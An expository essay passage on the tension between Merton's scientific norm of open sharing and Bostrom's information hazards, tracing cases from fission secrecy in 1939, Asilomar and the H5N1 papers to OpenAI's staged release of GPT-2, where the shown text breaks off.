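# Merton's norm of open sharing and hazardous information in AI publication

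## Merton's rule against secrecy and Bostrom's account of harmful truths

Modern science depends on researchers publishing their findings so that colleagues anywhere can use, criticise or extend them. In 1942 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described this practice as a moral rule, which he called "communism". Under this rule, scientific findings belong to everyone, and researchers have a duty to communicate what they find. Many later writers prefer the term "communalism", since the rule has nothing to do with the political system.

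Some true findings can help people do great harm. Since 1939, when physicists began to consider secrecy over nuclear fission, scientists have argued about when they may withhold such findings. Biologists have had the same argument over engineered DNA and influenza viruses, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) over their models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the general term "information hazard" for this danger in 2011. The argument is hard to settle because publishing a dangerous finding spreads it but also lets other experts check it, and they might show that it is wrong or less dangerous than it looked.

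### Merton's norm of communism

Merton wrote *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) while writers in Nazi Germany were contrasting "Aryan" science with a supposedly inferior "non-Aryan" kind. He wanted to identify the ethos of science, the values and rules that scientists feel bound by. Nobody had codified these rules, so he inferred them from scientists' habits, their writings on the scientific spirit and their indignation when someone broke the rules. He found four norms: universalism (scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it), communism, disinterestedness (the profession polices its members so that self-serving claims do not benefit those who make them) and organized skepticism (scientists suspend judgement until they have examined evidence and logic). All four serve what Merton took to be the goal of science, "the extension of certified knowledge", but he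 thought scientists also obey them because they believe the norms are right.

Merton's norm of communism treats discoveries as a common heritage because every discoverer builds on the work of predecessors and colleagues. Boyle's law carries its discoverer's name, but that gives neither Boyle nor his heirs any special right to use the law or to decide who else may. Merton argued that scientists fight so bitterly over who came first because recognition is the only property a discoverer has. Newton and Leibniz both claimed the calculus, and their nations joined the dispute, but neither side doubted that the calculus was common property.

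If findings belong to the community, withholding one deprives it of something it owns. Merton called secrecy the "antithesis" of the norm. His example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English natural philosopher who left important discoveries unpublished. Scientists admire Cavendish's talent and perhaps his modesty, but Merton thought the modesty "seriously misplaced", and he cited the novelist Aldous Huxley, who found such a man "selfish and anti-social". Those words make sense only if Cavendish owed his findings to other people. Merton concluded that scientists condemn the suppression of a discovery even when it serves no ulterior motive.

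Merton also applied the norm to commerce. A patent gives its owner an exclusive right to use an invention and often a right to leave it unused. Merton cited an 1897 American court decision that allowed an inventor to withhold knowledge from the public. He thought this conception of property plainly conflicted with the scientific one. He noted that some scientists had patented their work to make sure the public could use it.

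Shyness and profit are the only motives for secrecy that Merton considered at any length. He made no exception for findings that could do harm. He mentioned the bombing of Hiroshima only in a footnote added after the war, where he noted that the explosion had made many more scientists aware of the social consequences of their work, but he did not change the rule. This omission should not count as an argument against exceptions, because Merton was describing what scientists approve and condemn, and he never asked what a physicist ought to do with the design of a weapon.

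Publication serves three purposes in Merton's account, although he does not list them together. It spreads knowledge so that others can build on it. It earns scientists credit, since nobody can recognise a discovery they have not heard of. It also exposes claims to checking. Merton made this last point when he asked why science seemed to contain so little fraud. He thought it was because scientists' results are open to verification and come under "the exacting scrutiny of fellow experts", and he doubted that scientists were more honest than other people.

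Merton was too optimistic about the effect. Brooker and Allum (2024), in *Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture*, cite one review in which about 34 per cent of researchers admitted to at least one questionable practice, such as selective reporting of results, and a later one in which the figure was near 12.5 per cent. Publication makes checking possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it well. Merton's explanation is still relevant to dangerous findings, because checking requires competent readers, and he stressed that the general public often cannot tell a sound scientific claim from a spurious one. Submitting a finding to people who can test it is therefore different from spreading it to everyone, though a journal article usually does both.

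Scientists can also secure credit for a finding without sharing it. The sociologist Zuckerman (1988), in *Intellectual Property and Diverse Rights of Ownership in Science*, put Merton's point as the paradox that scientists can make a finding their own only by giving it away. She then described ways around it. The seventeenth-century chemist Robert Boyle feared theft of his ideas so much that he deposited sealed, dated accounts of his discoveries with the Royal Society, and French scientists left sealed packets with their own academy. A sealed packet secures priority without spreading the finding, but nobody can check what is inside. Zuckerman compared the custom with a technique, then new, that let mathematicians announce a proof without revealing its details. Cryptographers call such a method a zero-knowledge proof, and unlike a sealed packet, it can also convince a sceptic that the claim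 is true.

### Scientists who keep secrets

One objection to Merton's description is that scientists routinely keep secrets. Ian Mitroff, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, developed this objection in *Norms and Counter-Norms in a Select Group of the Apollo Moon Scientists* (1974). For three and a half years he followed 42 prominent scientists who studied the lunar rocks, and he concluded that each of Merton's norms has an opposing "counter-norm" that scientists also live by. Penn State's course notes, *Scientific norms and counter-norms* (2023), reproduce his table. The counter-norm to communism is "solitariness", which holds that discoverers have a right to protective control over what happens to their discoveries, and that secrecy becomes "a necessary moral act".

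Mitroff did not want to replace one list with the other. In a passage that Davis (2007) quotes in a mailing-list post, he wrote that each norm is restrained and that science would probably collapse if any were unrestrained. On this view, some secrecy helps science work, and a scientist who keeps quiet about unfinished results may be following a rule that colleagues accept.

Mitroff's evidence is better on bias than on secrecy. In *On the Fundamental Importance of the Social Psychology of Research*, he explained that the central question of the interviews was whether some scientists would cling to their favourite theories of the moon whatever the missions brought back. Nearly all of those he interviewed laughed at the idea of the dispassionate observer. This is strong evidence against disinterestedness as a description of how scientists behave, but little evidence of how often they hide results.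 The secrecy in Mitroff's table protects the discoverer's claim, so it is not a precedent for withholding a finding to protect the public.

Merton's essay already answered critics who point to bad behaviour. In 1914, after 93 German scientists and scholars signed a manifesto supporting their country's war, scientists on both sides accused the enemy's researchers of bias and dishonesty. Merton observed that nationalist bias is a disgrace only to people who accept an impersonal standard, so the accusations reaffirmed the norm of universalism. The same reasoning applies to Cavendish. A rule can be in force while people break it, and blaming them shows that it is. This reply is weaker where colleagues approve of the secrecy, as Mitroff believed they sometimes do, because nobody is blamed.

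Brooker and Allum analysed a 2021 survey of 39,699 researchers, most of them in Europe. A small majority endorsed the statement that researchers should openly share new findings with colleagues. *The Normative Orientations of Climate Scientists* summarises a survey of British academics that found both support for communism and a leaning towards secretiveness. Many scientists apparently hold the two attitudes at once, much as Mitroff said. Neither result settles the case of dangerous findings. The larger survey asked only about sharing "with colleagues", so a virologist could agree with the statement and still want to keep a pathogen's genetic sequence off the internet.

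### Bostrom's information hazards

Merton's critics had argued about whether scientists share their findings. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, drafted in 2009, examined the harm that sharing can do. He defined an information hazard as the risk created when true information spreads, or might spread, and could either do harm directly or help someone else to do it. He excluded false information because the harm that errors and lies can do is already familiar.

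An information hazard is defined by the risk of harm, so a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be one even if the technology turns out to be safe. Convergence Analysis, a research group, made this point when it later tried to clear up misuses of the term. It also advised against applying the label to whole fields, such as biology, because of a vague sense that a finding might be misused. The person at risk need not be the one who learns the information, and in the gravest cases the harm falls on many other people.

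Bostrom sorted hazards partly by the form in which information travels, and three of his six forms come up often in arguments over scientific publication. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, the idea that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be enough for a well-prepared team to work out the rest. Sometimes merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will do it. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to ideas or data that are already known. The other three forms are template hazards (people imitate a bad model), signaling hazards (an act reveals something about whoever performs it) and evocation hazards (a vivid account provokes reactions that a dry one would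 not).

An attention hazard is the least intuitive of the six, because it can arise from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has to search among a very large number of possible methods. Bostrom wrote that if experts talk mainly about defending against viral attacks, an adversary may learn from them that viruses are a promising method. Concealment can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices that others are hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom recalled that *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book of the 1980s, became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

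These differences affect how much checking a cautious scientist can preserve. With a data hazard, the scientist can announce the result and show the dangerous details only to a few competent reviewers. With an idea hazard, the announcement itself may reveal the dangerous idea, so even the review's existence has to be kept secret. An attention hazard complicates both arrangements, because readers learn where to look from a public statement that details have been withheld.

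Bostrom also sorted hazards by the kind of harm they lead to, and one of his distinctions separates private from public reasons for secrecy. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a rival gains information and grows stronger at one's expense, as when a firm fears for its trade secrets. A development hazard is the risk that progress in a field creates capabilities with bad consequences regardless of who the current rivals are, for instance because many individuals, groups or states could abuse them. Bostrom's examples include the physics that led to the atomic bomb, and DNA synthesis machines that grow cheaper while the genomes of smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus are publicly available. He admitted that the boundary between the two hazards is vague and that one technology can pose both.

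The same institution often has both reasons for secrecy. Zuckerman reported a 1980s survey in which a quarter of industry-funded university biotechnology researchers had produced findings that they could not publish without the sponsor's consent. Nobody needed to claim that those findings were dangerous. But an organisation that profits from secrecy, as an AI company may, has an incentive to describe a competitiveness hazard as a development hazard, and outsiders who cannot see the finding will struggle to tell which it is.

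### Kantrowitz's case against secrecy

Bostrom took an essay on this kind of suspicion seriously enough to quote it at length. In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989), an engineering professor at Dartmouth College and former head of a research laboratory, argued that secrecy weakens a democracy even in military technology, where the case for secrecy looks strongest. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr. Kantrowitz accepted that openness helps adversaries, but claimed that in a long peacetime rivalry it helps the open society more.

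Kantrowitz reasoned from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science as trial and the elimination of error. He argued that new ideas usually come from outside a hierarchy and win support there first, which is difficult if the project is secret. Removing errors from a secret project is harder still. Kantrowitz separated ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone important, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people have reasons of money, politics or prestige to defend. In open science, critics attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings. In a secret project, the dispute becomes a political fight, which the stronger party wins whether or not it is right. On this argument, secrecy shuts out Merton's second audience, the competent critics, or leaves inside only those who depend on the people they would have to criticise.

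Kantrowitz also wrote that access to classified information is the main source of power for many insiders, so they unsurprisingly regard publication as a threat to national security. He pointed to a 1982 executive order in which President Reagan forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or embarrassment, and he read the list of prohibitions as a guide to how secrecy can be misused. He thought secrecy had worked in the Second World War because the scientific organisations were new and such corruption takes time to spread.

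Kantrowitz's most telling example is the objection to open research in cryptography by the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States. The NSA feared that a few mathematicians without access to any secrets would alert other countries to weaknesses in their own codes. Kantrowitz argued that if a small open effort could find what other countries' secret services had missed, it could also find what the NSA had missed, and the warning would make Americans safer. He proposed "uncoupled" open programmes, which would run alongside classified work without access to it.

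The essay supports its broad historical claim with a few cases and a correlation between open societies and technical progress, but it does not compare secret projects with similar open ones. Kantrowitz also allowed more exceptions than the title suggests. He approved of concealing the positions of submarines, and he wanted to keep the design of missile decoys secret while publishing the science behind them. The decoy proposal would already stop dangerous details from spreading while keeping part of the work open to criticism.

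Bostrom conceded much of this, agreeing that secrecy breeds corruption and that policies restricting information have often served special interests. But he argued that knowledge is still often harmful, and that future science may produce information whose misuse would cause enormous harm, up to existential catastrophe (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). Kantrowitz was measuring strength relative to a rival, so this does not refute him. By his measure, openness is better if one's own side gains more from it than the other side does. But that measure leaves out discoveries that any small group could use against everybody, and having learned more than a rival does little to protect an open society from those. Kantrowitz foresaw military uses of AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology comparable in impact to nuclear weapons, and he concluded that living with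 them would take much more openness.

### Two responses and the norm hazard

Bostrom catalogued the ways true information can cause harm, but he recommended no policy. He wrote that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is "no response". The benefits of information may be so large that societies invest too little in it even after accounting for every hazard, and ignorance is often the greater danger. When action is needed, suppression is only one option. If partial information is causing the harm, supplying the rest may help. People can also choose not to make a discovery. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead in conventional arms that rushing to invent a fission bomb would make it less safe, because the secret would eventually leak and the country would lose its lead.

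Bostrom ended by describing two opposed attitudes. People who hold the first would qualify the "unquestioning commitment" to truth that universities profess, and would regard a motto like Harvard's *Veritas* as naïve. They would have society consider which areas of knowledge to promote, which to leave alone and which perhaps to impede, and would include outsiders in the decision because scholars are biased in favour of their own fields. People who hold the second accept that truth sometimes harms but think that people do better on balance as loyal supporters of enlightenment, given what free inquiry has achieved and the danger of curtailing it. They may also hope that a far more transparent society would prevent the worst misuses of new technology. Bostrom said that choosing between the two attitudes is not easy.

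Bostrom suggested that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is a norm hazard, one of the types in his own catalogue. A norm hazard arises when a social norm depends on what people expect of one another and some information could upset those expectations. In a country with little corruption, honest people prosper, but if they learn that others are taking bribes, honesty begins to look foolish and the norm may give way. Even a small change to one norm can weaken others. In his view, norms of truth-seeking and truthful reporting are fragile, and "convenient exceptions" could destroy them. The case for publishing everything would then depend on accepting that some information does harm.

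The suggestion fits Merton's observations about 1914. Scientists reaffirm the rule when they condemn a breach, but they come to expect more breaches when they excuse one. Bostrom was writing about exceptions that are convenient or "too readily excused", however, which leaves room for an exception that researchers would find burdensome to claim and that others could inspect. He gave no evidence of how fragile the norm is. Most of Brooker and Allum's respondents still endorsed open sharing in 2021, after decades of military and industrial secrecy, so the norm has survived many exceptions, though a single survey cannot show whether support used to be higher.

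## Biologists and physicists face dangerous findings, 1939–2012

The argument over dangerous findings began with nuclear fission. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and physicists saw that if each split released spare neutrons, a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb might be possible. Early in 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, asked colleagues in America and Europe not to publish results about those neutrons. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs in *Nature* that spring, and American physicists then saw little point in withholding similar results. Szilard's plan needed every laboratory to agree, so one refusal defeated it. A narrower arrangement worked better in 1940, when Europe was at war. American journals agreed to send papers on fission to a committee that the physicist Gregory Breit had organised under the National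 Research Council. Some papers did not appear until the war was over, though a few competent physicists could read them in the meantime.

### Asilomar restrained experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria, often *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), an open letter in *Science*, warned that the new DNA might spread from such bacteria into human, animal or plant populations with unpredictable effects. The eleven signatories, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins, and the second would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause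 cancer, to DNA that copies itself. The signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated the danger and that a pause would hold back some worthwhile research.

Berg's committee wanted biologists to leave certain experiments undone, whereas Szilard in 1939 wanted physicists to continue their experiments but keep the results quiet. Time's *Doomsday* compared the two appeals, a comparison that obscures this important difference. The biologists' appeal was also more successful. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many scientists protested but everyone observed the pause.

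The letter also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, 21 of them from the news media. The organisers drafted a statement at the end of the third day. On the last day the participants argued over it section by section and voted on amendments by show of hands.

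Participants at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed that most research on recombinant DNA could resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommends building containment into the design of every experiment and matching its effectiveness to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It describes four levels of containment, ranging from laboratories where staff wear coats and do not eat, drink or smoke to ones where they work behind air locks and shower before leaving. For riskier experiments, the participants added a biological barrier by requiring bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They expected the first estimates of risk to be partly guesswork, so they wanted strict safeguards at the start and revisions as knowledge improved.

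Some experiments remained off limits because no available containment seemed adequate. Scientists were to defer copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

None of these restrictions applied to publication. The participants agreed to make safer bacteria and DNA carriers "freely available to all interested investigators", and they wanted annual workshops and courses for newcomers. The organisers urged journals to print the statement as quickly as possible. However, they published no proceedings of the discussions and proposed that the National Academy of Sciences forbid copying of the audio tapes, because they had promised participants that the tapes were only for the archive. That promise protected people who had spoken frankly and was unrelated to hiding a dangerous result.

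The participants feared accidents, and openness suited that danger because a laboratory is less likely to have an accident if its staff know the risks and can obtain safer strains. Openness also let other scientists test whether the weakened bacteria died outside the laboratory. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers check this before relying on the bacteria.

Some recent papers on AI nevertheless cite Asilomar as a precedent for restricting what scientists publish. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, presents Asilomar and the later dispute over H5N1 influenza as evidence that "dissemination may be restricted" when public health is at serious risk. Asilomar is a precedent for self-regulation, as the paper says, but the conference's summary statement does not support the claim about dissemination.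 Deferring an experiment does leave nothing to disseminate, but this is the option Bostrom described as choosing not to make a discovery. It avoids the conflict between spreading a finding and checking it, because no finding exists.

The summary statement is also a poor guide to deliberate misuse, which the organisers kept off the agenda. *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (South Seattle Emerald, 2025) summarises *Money and murder*, Cobb's (2025) fiftieth-anniversary article in *Nature*. It explains that the organisers knew many participants were worried about biological warfare, but excluded the subject on the grounds that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covered it. Three Soviet scientists at the meeting concealed their links to a secret programme that intended to use the new techniques for weapons. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by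 the campaign group GMWatch (2025), described the meeting's focus as "on the means, not the ends". Excluding deliberate misuse made open publication look almost harmless.

According to the South Seattle Emerald, one of Asilomar's organisers learned that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had applied to patent a basic technique of the field. The organiser kept this secret because the news would have made the scientists look eager to profit from ending the pause. The patent later brought in about $255 million.

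### The H5N1 papers

In the following decades, the discussion came to centre on deliberate misuse. Berg (2012), in *The Dual-Use Conundrum*, recalled that a committee of the National Academy of Sciences adopted the term "dual use" in 2004 for work that creates microorganisms with scientific value that someone could also deliberately misuse. Berg published the editorial a few months after the first serious attempt to keep the details of such work out of scientific journals.

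The attempt concerned H5N1, a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. The World Health Organization had counted 604 confirmed human cases and 357 deaths up to May 2012, according to Gottron and Shea (2012) in *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for the US Congress. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. Nobody knew whether the virus could evolve to spread easily between people, and the US government paid two groups to find out what genetic changes that would take. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. By 2011 each group had made a virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines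 and drugs worked against it. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

That autumn, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both manuscripts. On 20 December 2011 the National Institutes of Health announced the board's unanimous advice that the journals publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board's members explained their reasons the following January in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They called the advice "an unprecedented recommendation for work in the life sciences", which they would be unlikely to say if Asilomar had restricted publication. They correctly cited Asilomar as a precedent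 for pausing research.

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in experiments that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. The World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, on 16–17 February. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the group wanted a longer pause, and full publication after there had been time to explain the work to the public. The pause lasted about a year.

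The US board met again on 29–30 March to consider revised manuscripts, question the two scientists and hear a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the members voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper. They voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, six months after the board's first advice became public.

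### The arguments over redaction

The board's first worry was that a hostile person, group or government would use the papers as instructions. Its members put great weight on how large the disaster could be, since H5N1 had killed a far larger share of the people known to have caught it than the 1918 influenza had. Butler and Ledford (2012), in *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*, reported that the board also feared an accident, because published details would lead more laboratories to work on the viruses and make an escape more likely. Sharing, which had looked like a protection against accidents at Asilomar, could therefore also increase the risk of one.

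Critics of redaction replied that public health workers needed the details. Field scientists had already found each of the mutations in Fouchier's virus separately in natural H5N1 viruses, so a laboratory that knew the full list might recognise a dangerous strain early. Governments could also use the results to choose strains for vaccines and decide how much to stockpile. However, Gottron and Shea noted that some experts thought existing surveillance too weak to use the information, and that a list of known mutations might lead people to miss others with the same effect. Kawaoka preferred to look for dangerous traits instead of particular mutations.

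Another objection was that the details were already beyond any committee's control. Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and journal editors, peer reviewers and officials had read the manuscripts before the board advised cutting them. This weakens the case for redaction only partly, because listeners at a conference do not usually leave with a full protocol, and a few dozen known readers are a much smaller risk than everyone with access to a library.

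The experts who voted on Fouchier's paper had the whole manuscript and the chance to question him, yet they disagreed partly about what he had made. The majority concluded that the viruses in the revised manuscripts did not appear to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought the viruses in Fouchier's manuscript appeared to be both. They also judged that the paper could help someone misuse the research in the near term, and doubted that it would soon help surveillance.

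Limited review corrected some errors. The medical news site MDedge reported that Fouchier told an open meeting in February that the virus was neither as transmissible nor as harmful as the first press accounts had suggested. The revised manuscripts included clarifications from the WHO meeting, which the board gave as one reason for changing its mind. Merton's "fellow experts" could therefore do some of their work before publication. But people outside the room could not repeat the assessment, because the board also relied on unpublished data about the spread of the virus and on the classified briefing, and it did not explain how much weight it gave each reason. The public had to trust whichever insiders won the vote, a difficulty Kantrowitz would have recognised. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained in a letter to the National Institutes of Health that a flawed process had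 produced flawed decisions.

### Why redaction failed

The board originally planned for journals to remove the dangerous details and for the government to give them to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need. Nobody had built a system for sharing the details this way. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, in which countries, and what would happen if a reader passed the details on. In March the board mentioned unsolved legal questions, and its majority and minority both still described such a system as a critical need. Without it, redaction would have kept the details from the surveillance laboratories that might use them.

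International agreements complicated the plan to prevent a man-made pandemic by withholding results. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO member states adopted in 2011, countries share samples of flu viruses and can expect a share of the benefits from research on them. Gottron and Shea explained that countries supplying samples might regard withheld results as a breach of this agreement and stop sending viruses. The board came to share this concern. Losing those samples could have left the world less prepared for a natural pandemic.

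The US government also had little power over publication. It does not bar researchers from publishing unless it classifies their work, and the health department had no authority over journals. In 2005 the department had failed to sway the publisher of a paper on botulinum toxin. National borders made control harder, since Kawaoka had sent American research to a British journal and Fouchier had sent Dutch research to an American one. The two journals waited voluntarily. If either had refused, the government could have done little more than object, much as Szilard could only object to the publication in Paris.

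These obstacles would have mattered less if someone had examined the projects before they began. By the time the board saw the manuscripts, the viruses existed, people were talking about them, and two respected groups had years of work waiting for publication. The board wrote that institutions should identify such problems early in research, before a manuscript is ready for publication. In February, the bioethicist Ruth Faden and the vaccine expert Ruth Karron, both at Johns Hopkins University, had argued for "prospective review by an international body", according to Medical Xpress' *Researchers weigh in on ethics of H5N1 research* (2012).

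Late review also limits what redaction can achieve. Redaction can remove a data hazard, but the board wanted the world to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, and that idea was itself a possible hazard. Early review could have prevented both, but it would also have denied health officials the warning. Reviewers cannot foresee every dangerous result, though this one would have required little foresight because the aim of the experiments was plain from the start. Review at publication remains necessary for scientists who unexpectedly find something dangerous in an ordinary project.

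### Dual-use biology since 2012

The US government responded by turning to earlier stages of research. On 29 March 2012, the day the board began its second review, the government released a policy requiring federal agencies to look for dual-use risks in the life sciences research they fund. A broader policy in 2024 added rules for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and made institutions responsible for identifying risky projects. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible in ways that could endanger society) until a new policy was ready. The order also required officials to revise or replace the 2024 policy. These measures resemble Asilomar more than the redaction plan, since they work mainly by controlling experiments.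 They rely mainly on federal funding, so they have less influence over private laboratories or scientists abroad.

Journals still make many of the decisions about publication. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* summarises a meeting on 30 September 2025 with publishers, editors and a publisher of preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. Editors described asking authors to declare risks, sending doubtful papers to specialists and passing the hardest cases to senior staff. They did not all define dual-use research in the same way, and they worried about gaps in expertise as AI enters biology. They called for more consistent assessments and better handling of sensitive data and computer code. They also recognised that authors can avoid a careful journal by publishing elsewhere. In 2011 two editors could hold back the H5N1 papers for months, but an author who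 posts a preprint may make the work public before any editor can delay it.

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive material reaches bioRxiv, a large preprint server for biology. They searched the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 for words on official control lists, such as the names of pathogens, which left 2,361 papers. They then had a language model, GPT-4.1, score the 1,000 most recent of these three times on 17 criteria, each from 0 to 5. They flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

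The 23 per cent is a share of the papers that the researchers had already selected for suspicious words, not of all biology preprints. If the older papers in the group resembled the recent ones, the total would be about 550, or roughly 1 per cent of the collection, plus whatever the word search missed. Even this estimate is uncertain, because the model's repeated scores agreed well enough for exploratory work on only eight of the 17 criteria and met the usual standard for firm conclusions on none. A second model gave the same papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Sharma and colleagues also label several criteria inconsistently across the paper, so it is sometimes unclear what a flag means, and they did not have human experts check the results on any large scale.

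The study shows that an inexpensive automatic search can produce a list for experts to read, but it cannot show how many preprints would help someone cause harm, because titles and abstracts seldom contain the methods that the US board wanted to remove in 2011. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend open summaries with controlled access to high-risk methods. A similar plan failed for H5N1 because nobody had a way to vet readers. In 2025 researchers working on AI-designed toxins set up a tiered access system to vet readers.

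## GPT-2 and the first publication rules for AI, 2019–2021

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and it can write by predicting one word after another. GPT-2 had learned from eight million web pages, and it produced a passable news story from a two-sentence prompt about unicorns in the Andes. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts.

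OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (also called parameters), the 1.5 billion numbers that anyone would need to run it. This was nearly the reverse of the H5N1 redaction plan, because OpenAI described its method and withheld the finished product. OpenAI acknowledged that a laboratory with enough money and skill could therefore build a copy. It hoped to limit how many organisations would release one at first, to give AI researchers time to discuss the implications.

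AI researchers had come to expect more than a paper, though a paper might seem to satisfy Merton's norm, which covers findings. Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work described the open sharing of software as routine and expected in the field. Without the model, other researchers could not easily build on GPT-2 or test OpenAI's claims about it.

### Four releases in nine months

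In its February announcement, OpenAI set no date for releasing the full model and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May, as MIT Technology Review reported. In a staged release, a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model and studies the effects of each before publishing the next. OpenAI also shared the larger versions early with selected partners.

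| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | none reported |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1,558 million | 100% | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Cornell University researchers' surveys of whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019) reports that in an earlier Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had chosen which samples to show, to imitate a real disinformation campaign, so the result applies only to GPT-2 output that a person has screened.

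OpenAI treated the small gain in credibility between the last two versions as a reason to release the largest. That was reasonable, since the 774-million-parameter version was already public. But if a developer compares each version only with the one before, every increase in a long series can look small, even when few people would have approved the total increase at once.

OpenAI also studied whether software could recognise GPT-2's writing. In August it put the accuracy of existing methods in the low to mid-90s per cent and estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. By November its own detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text. The shortfall matters because people write most of the posts a website checks. Suppose a site checks a million posts, 10,000 of them synthetic, with a detector that catches 95 per cent of the synthetic posts and wrongly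 flags 5 per cent of the others. It would flag 9,500 synthetic posts and 49,500 human ones. A detector with 99.9 per cent accuracy on both kinds would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones.

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and researchers at the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI noted on 20 August that nobody had publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put their own replication online.

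OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was feasible. They trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, and it produced propaganda for each ideology. But when OpenAI released the full model, it reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* (2019) that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no instances of this, and it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

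### The case against withholding

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had not shown that GPT-2 was dangerous. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued this in a February blog post preserved at Zeus News. He called GPT-2 good but ordinary work that any of dozens of strong laboratories might have produced within a month or two, and he asked what OpenAI could achieve by withholding it. Lipton did accept that machine-written text posed some risk, and had thought so since 2015, when he trained a model to imitate individual product reviewers.

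Lipton was largely right about how soon others could build such a model, but he may have underrated the advance. LAMBADA, a standard test, measures how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. Results are usually given as perplexity, roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. GPT-2 scored 8.6, where the previous record was 99 and people score about 1 or 2. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, stressed this result in OpenAI's defence. But a large technical advance is not necessarily dangerous, and the test did not measure harm.

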